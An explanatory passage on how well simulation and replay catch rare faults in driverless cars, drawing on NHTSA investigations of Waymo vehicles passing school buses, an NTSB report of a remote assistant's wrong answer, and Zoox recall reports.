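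Rare faults are easier to find when a driverless service covers many miles. When NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation in October 2025, it noted that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and judged it very likely that similar incidents had already happened. At that rate, a fault that occurs once per million miles appears about twice a week. The same fault would have only about a 22% chance of appearing in a 250,000-mile replay like Nuro's, even with a perfect simulator.

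The November 2025 fix may not have been enough. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA began reviewing whether the fix had worked in November 2026, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said every affected car had it. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, the agency also wants to identify what caused the later incidents.

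NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigator, describes a Waymo car that correctly stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The car prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. A replay that tested only the planner, or that assumed correct answers from remote staff, would not have included this failure. To cover it, a developer would have to simulate wrong and delayed answers and check whether the car can detect an obvious mistake.

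Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, mentions simulation in its recalls as a way to test repairs. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037*, an e-scooter rider struck a stopped Zoox vehicle in San Francisco on 8 May 2025 and fell beside it. The vehicle then began to move but did not touch the rider. Zoox suspended its driverless service, found the cause, and tested new software in simulation and on vehicles. NHTSA describes a similar sequence in a Zoox recall from a month earlier.

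None of these recall reports states that simulation had missed the fault before release. They would be more useful for judging replay if they recorded whether engineers had already tested the old release in similar simulated situations, and whether they could reproduce the failure in simulation afterward.
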